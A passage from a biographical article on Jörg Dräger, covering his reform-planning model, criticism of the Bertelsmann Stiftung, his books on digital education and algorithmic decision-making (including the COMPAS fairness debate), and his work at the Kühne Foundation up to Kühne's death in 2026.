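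The result was the *ReformKompass*, a planning model that the three explain in a textbook first published in 2014. *Wie politische Ideen Wirklichkeit werden* (Dräger, Tillmann and Frick, 2015) divides a reform into four phases: getting the issue onto the agenda, drafting and deciding, putting the decision into practice, and checking the results throughout. In each phase, reformers need expertise, communication and enough power to prevail. A small "core strategic group" plans and steers the whole process, and must include experts on the subject, people who can explain it and people who can win over important supporters. The group should also involve citizens, because a reform seldom succeeds without them.

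The authors illustrate each requirement with a German case. The introduction of parental allowance shows the value of expertise. The Hartz labour market reforms of the early 2000s were passed but poorly communicated, and the quota for women in business partly succeeded against strong resistance. The last chapter applies the model to a proposed National Education Council, which did not yet exist and was meant to make standards more comparable across the states.

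The three past cases make the model easy to understand, but they don't test it. A test would require predictions made beforehand, because anyone who knows how a reform ended can find good or bad communication in it. The book, aimed at practitioners as well as students, deliberately stays out of the academic debate.

In *Der Reformkompass*, an assessment on the model's own website, the political scientist Friedbert Rüb raised a deeper problem. He wrote that politics is above all a struggle for power, in which people may want votes or office as much as any particular policy. The model accounts for power, but only as something reformers need to carry out a good plan. Many of those involved treat the plan as a means of gaining power, so they have little reason to follow the model when doing so would hurt them at the next election.

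### Criticism of the foundation's influence

Critics of the Bertelsmann Stiftung object that it shapes public policy without a mandate from voters. Unlike a senator, its board members do not answer to parliament and cannot lose office at the next election. The foundation can also influence a debate in several ways at once. The CHE, for example, had advised Dräger's ministry and ranked Hamburg's universities before it hired him as managing director. The sociologists' complaint that ministries might rely on a flawed ranking was also about unelected influence.

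The foundation's link with the company also raises a suspicion of self-interest. The left-wing weekly Jungle World argued of Bonin's study that businesses need foreign workers and therefore want to dispel the belief that immigrants burden the welfare system. That may explain why the foundation chose the question, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong. Jungle World itself noted that even Sinn did not dispute the €3,300 as such.

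The foundation replies that it serves the common good, favours no party and works independently of Bertelsmann. Its board of trustees both advises and supervises it, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2023). Its appointments make the separation less clear. Brigitte Mohn, the founder's daughter, chairs the executive board. In July 2026 Andreas Pinkwart, a leading Free Democrat and former deputy premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, moved from the board of trustees to the executive board, as the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) announced. These appointments do not show that the company dictates the foundation's projects. But even a completely independent foundation would have no mandate, so independence from the company would not answer the objection about democracy.

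The foundation's power is limited because elected politicians must adopt what it proposes. Dräger campaigned for a National Education Council in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in June 2018, after the federal government had promised to create one. In November 2019 Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg withdrew their support, and the plan collapsed.

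## Digitalisation, algorithms and the Kühne Foundation, 2015–2026

Dräger wanted schools to give weak pupils more individual attention, which takes a lot of teachers' time. From 2015 he looked to software for part of the solution, and he soon became interested in software that judges people outside school as well. He took charge of digitalisation on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's board and mentored young entrepreneurs at its Founders Foundation. In his CV, he describes his research as an attempt to understand "how algorithms and the internet change our societies".

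### Software for schools

Dräger wrote *Die digitale Bildungsrevolution* ("The digital education revolution", 2015) with Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a colleague at the Bertelsmann Stiftung. They expected software to make individual teaching affordable for many people. A teacher with 30 pupils usually has to give them all the same lesson, which is too easy for some and too hard for others. A program can record which exercises each pupil gets right and choose the next one accordingly.

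Some schools in New York already worked this way with a mathematics programme called Teach to One. Pupils took a short test at the end of each lesson. Overnight, the software drew up a plan for the next day, assigning some pupils to a teacher, some to a small group and others to exercises on a screen.

The authors also hoped that online courses would bring good teaching to people without access to a good university. In September 2015 the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran an interview with Dräger headlined "This will be an attack on the elites". If employers can see what applicants can do, a degree from a famous university counts for less.

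That autumn the two wrote an essay for *Die Zeit* titled "Humboldt gegen Orwell" ("Humboldt versus Orwell"). Wilhelm von Humboldt, who reformed Prussian education in the early nineteenth century, wanted it to develop each person's abilities to the full. Orwell stands for surveillance. Humboldt's aim is hard to separate from surveillance here, because software can only adapt to pupils if it records their mistakes. A university that can predict which students will probably fail can use the same prediction to offer them extra help or to refuse them admission, so much depends on who may see it and what they may use it for.

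The evidence for personalised learning is weaker than the word "revolution" suggests. A later evaluation of Teach to One in Elizabeth, New Jersey, found no clear improvement in state test results. This may be partly because the tests covered each year group's material, while the software often sent weaker pupils back to earlier topics.

Ralf Lankau, a professor of media theory in Offenburg, is among the sharpest German critics of digital teaching. He argues that people learn from other people, and that software which constantly measures pupils controls them more than it educates them. He also suspects commercial motives. The company Bertelsmann was expanding its own education business, buying the American e-learning firm Relias in 2014 and investing in Udacity, a provider of online courses. Dräger made a more modest claim in a 2017 newspaper interview, calling digital media aids to teaching.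 He thereby addressed the fear that computers will replace teachers, but not Lankau's objection to constant measurement.

### *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt turned to society as a whole in *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen* (2019). The English edition, *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines* (Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, 2020), appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. The book is mainly about software that makes or prepares decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview.

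An algorithm is a fixed series of steps for solving a problem, like the method for long division. In some decision systems, people write the rules, such as a minimum grade for applicants. In others, the software derives the rules from past cases. A recruitment program might compare the files of former applicants with their later success in the company, then score new applicants by how closely they resemble those who did well.

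Dräger and his co-author see great benefits in such systems. Doctors could prevent cancer, and the police could stop crimes before they happen. Applicants could get the job they want without knowing the right people, and judges could free themselves from unconscious prejudice. Human decisions are often unfair too. A recruiter who prefers former classmates discriminates without leaving a record. Software can at least be tested by entering the same file twice under different names and comparing the scores.

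The dangers they describe come from the same abilities. One is the loss of solidarity in health care. Suppose nine people will each need treatment costing €1,000 next year and a tenth will need treatment costing €21,000. If nobody knows who the tenth person is, an insurer can charge all ten €3,000. Once software can identify that person, a competitor can offer the other nine a policy for little more than €1,000, and the sick person has to pay the rest. The ten no longer share the risk, even though the software made no mistake. Germany's statutory health insurance largely avoids this problem because contributions depend on income, so the remedy lies in insurance law more than in rules for algorithms.

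They also warn that software could shut some people out of the job market completely. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten companies, each with a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all use the same program, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 30 percent. A shared program can therefore do much more harm to the people it misjudges than human recruiters would, even if it makes no more errors.

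Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want to keep the technology, but they call for a public debate about what algorithms should be used for and for effective checks on those that affect people's lives. Reframetech, a Bertelsmann Stiftung website, summarises their argument about intelligent machines as "We should deal with them before we get used to them". They also want the state to prevent monopolies so that there is a variety of systems, and developers, users and the public to understand algorithms better. The example of the ten companies shows why variety matters, because checking each company separately would not reveal that they all depend on the same program.

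### Two meanings of fairness

Court decisions, one of the book's subjects, show why public debate is needed as well as technical checks. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It calculates a risk score from a person's criminal record and their answers to a long questionnaire, which has no question about race. In Broward County, Florida, judges saw the scores when they decided whether to release people before trial.

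In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there with whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who were not, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same for both groups, since black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate.

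Both sides could be right, as a simplified example shows. In one group of 100 people, the police will arrest 50 again, and in a second group of 100, they will arrest 25 again. The program marks 60 people in the first group as dangerous, of whom 36 are arrested again. It marks 25 in the second, of whom 15 are arrested again. In both groups 60 percent of its warnings are correct, so it treats them equally by the company's definition. But in the first group it wrongly marks 24 of the 50 people who are not arrested again, or 48 percent. In the second it wrongly marks 10 of 75, or 13 percent.

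If the two groups have different rearrest rates and a program's warnings are sometimes wrong, the program cannot treat the groups equally on all three measures: the share of warnings that are right, the share of harmless people wrongly marked and the share of future offenders caught. In the example, it could wrongly mark 16 percent of the harmless people in each group and be right in 60 percent of its warnings for each, but it would then catch only 24 percent of the future offenders in the first group, against 72 percent in the second. Better code cannot remove this conflict. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and in a democracy there is a good case for leaving that to elected politicians or the courts.

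Another problem is that the program learns from arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one district more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. The program then gives these people higher scores, and more of them await trial in jail.

### The ethics-of-algorithms project and Algo.Rules

The book drew on a larger project on the ethics of algorithms, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung began in 2017. Dräger was the board member responsible for the project and promoted its ideas in public, while staff and outside experts did most of the research. For instance, *Machines in the Service of humankind?* (Krüger and Lischka, 2018) collected dozens of proposals for making algorithms serve social needs, to counter the belief that technology develops by itself and people can only adapt to it.

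The project's most practical result was Algo.Rules, a set of nine rules for designing algorithmic systems, published in 2019. The foundation developed them with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, with contributions from several hundred people in research, business, government and civil society. There is no sign that Dräger wrote the rules himself. Under the rules, those responsible for a system should record its aims and expected effects before using it. They should also tell people when software is involved in a decision, explain how it works, monitor its effects and provide a way to complain.

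Algo.Rules covers the whole life of a system, which is sensible, since a program that works well at first can go wrong when the people it is used on change. Its weakness is that it is voluntary, and a company with a harmful but profitable system has the least reason to follow it.

The EU has since gone further with its AI Act of 2024, which classes software that selects job applicants or decides on university admission as high-risk and requires documentation, risk management and human oversight. These obligations take effect in stages. The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. It has much in common with what Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wanted, but many others were calling for similar rules, so it is hard to say whether their book influenced it.

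### The move to the Kühne Foundation

Dräger left the Bertelsmann Stiftung at the end of 2021, after thirteen and a half years on its board. He had been a trustee of the Kühne Foundation since 2008 and became executive director of its board on 1 April 2022, as the foundation announced in *Dr. Jörg Dräger to become Executive Director of the Board of Trustees*. He works at its head office in Schindellegi, a village south of Lake Zurich.

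Klaus-Michael Kühne, who built the Hamburg family firm Kühne+Nagel into one of the world's largest logistics companies, had set up the foundation with his parents in 1976. Like the Bertelsmann Stiftung, it mostly runs its own projects, but these are more often hospitals, courses and aid programmes than policy proposals. Around 2024 it was spending almost 50 million Swiss francs a year and had nearly 600 employees. The Kühne-Stiftung's anniversary book *50 Jahre* (2026) lists about 800 staff, including 500 at the foundation's medical campus in Davos. The campus combines a clinic with research, mainly on allergies and heart disease.

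Logistics is the foundation's oldest field. In 2010 the foundation opened the Kühne Logistics University (KLU), a private university in Hamburg, which has had a second campus in Ho Chi Minh City since 2025. HELP Logistics advises aid organisations and governments on getting supplies to disaster areas, and LEARN Logistics works with African universities on courses that reach 10,000 students a year. A climate centre in Hamburg, founded in 2024, looks for ways to cut emissions from transport and remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In culture the foundation only gives money, mainly to classical music in Hamburg, Salzburg, Lucerne and Zurich.

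Two years after he started, Dräger explained his aims in an interview with The Philanthropist, *Responsible Globalisation*. He said many of the projects share the question of how knowledge and education can help to shape globalisation responsibly. He planned to expand the climate work most. The interview does not mention AI, but it does include several of his older convictions. He still wanted universities to compete for the best ideas, and he expected the heads of the foundation's nine subsidiaries to act like entrepreneurs and earn some of their own income instead of waiting for money from head office.

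He also defended the KLU's tuition fees, arguing that students value an education more if they pay for it: "a free pizza never tastes as good as the one you paid for". He said the state or foundations should offer scholarships and loans to those who cannot afford the fees. Fees are easier to defend at the KLU than they were when he was a senator, because anyone who doesn't want to pay can study at Hamburg's public universities, which no longer charge general tuition fees.

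Dräger told The Philanthropist that foundations should not replace the state or private companies. They can try risky ideas that a government would avoid because it has to answer to voters, and if an idea works, the state or business should take it over. Critics of the Bertelsmann Stiftung had objected that it did not answer to voters. This objection is weaker when a foundation runs an allergy clinic than when it tries to change a law, but a foundation that pays for a pilot project still influences what the state is later asked to fund.

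From January 2026 Dräger shared the management with Niklas Wilmking, a former board member of the logistics company Schenker. As managing director, Wilmking took charge of everything related to logistics, including the climate centre and the offices in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. He reported directly to Kühne, the chair, and worked closely with Dräger, according to the Kühne Foundation.

### After Kühne's death

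Kühne died on 24 August 2026, aged 89. He had no children and left his fortune to the foundation. Euronews' *Death of Germany's richest man creates a giant charitable foundation* (2026) values the fortune at €42.2 billion and reports that it passed to the foundation tax-free because his home canton has no inheritance tax. Swissinfo's *With no heirs, Kühne's Swiss foundation gets $49 billion fortune* (2026) gives about the same amount in dollars. Bilanz's *Klaus-Michael Kühne* (2026) estimates it at 21 billion francs, roughly half as much.

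Even on the lower estimate, the foundation's spending in 2024 was less than a quarter of one percent of Kühne's fortune. But it cannot simply spend the rest. According to the Kühne Foundation's *about us* page, Kühne held his main investments through Kühne Holding, which owns the majority of Kühne+Nagel, 30 percent of the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd and a large stake in Lufthansa. How much more the foundation can do will depend largely on the dividends and how much of them the trustees release for its projects.

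The inheritance also makes it harder to keep the foundation apart from the companies. Dräger had called the foundation and Kühne+Nagel "separate worlds" and insisted that it was not a corporate foundation. But in his foreword to the anniversary book, Kühne wrote that he and his parents had also seen the foundation as a way to secure long-term control of Kühne+Nagel. The clinics and courses may well run independently of the company, but the foundation's trustees are now responsible for both.

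Thomas Staehelin, a lawyer who had been vice-chair, succeeded Kühne as chair. Bilanz describes him as a transitional figure. By late November the board had nine members, including Kühne's widow Christine, Karl Gernandt, who chairs Kühne Holding, and Jörg Wolle, who heads Kühne+Nagel. Thomas Buberl, chief executive of the insurer Axa, had just left, according to Bilanz's *Kühne-Stiftung* (2026).

Dräger seems to have kept his position, since Bilanz mentions no departure from the board other than Buberl's. An undated listing on the company-data site graph.swiss lists him as a board member who can sign for the foundation jointly with another person, but it still shows Kühne as chair, so it is little help for the period after Kühne's death. Dräger's daily work must have changed, since he used to talk to Kühne about the foundation almost every day.

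The largest project Kühne left unfinished is a new opera house for Hamburg, on the Baakenhöft quay in the HafenCity, the district where Dräger had founded a university twenty years earlier. Renovating the old opera house would cost more than €1 billion, according to estimates. Kühne promised up to €340 million for a new one. The city is providing the site free of charge. It is also paying €147.5 million for foundations, flood protection and other site-specific costs, and about €104 million to prepare the land and waterfront. The foundation bears all other costs and risks.

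Radio Hamburg's *Bau der neuen Hamburger Oper geht trotz Kühnes Tod wie geplant weiter* (2026) reported that the project would go ahead as planned after Kühne's death because the city's contract is with the foundation. Construction is not yet certain, however. News.at's *Der Tod von Klaus-Michael Kühne ändert nichts an Plänen für neue Hamburger Oper* (2026) explains that the architects, the city and the foundation will first spend two years working out the design and a reliable cost estimate, and the foundation will then make its final decision. If it agrees, work could start in early 2030 and finish in 2034.
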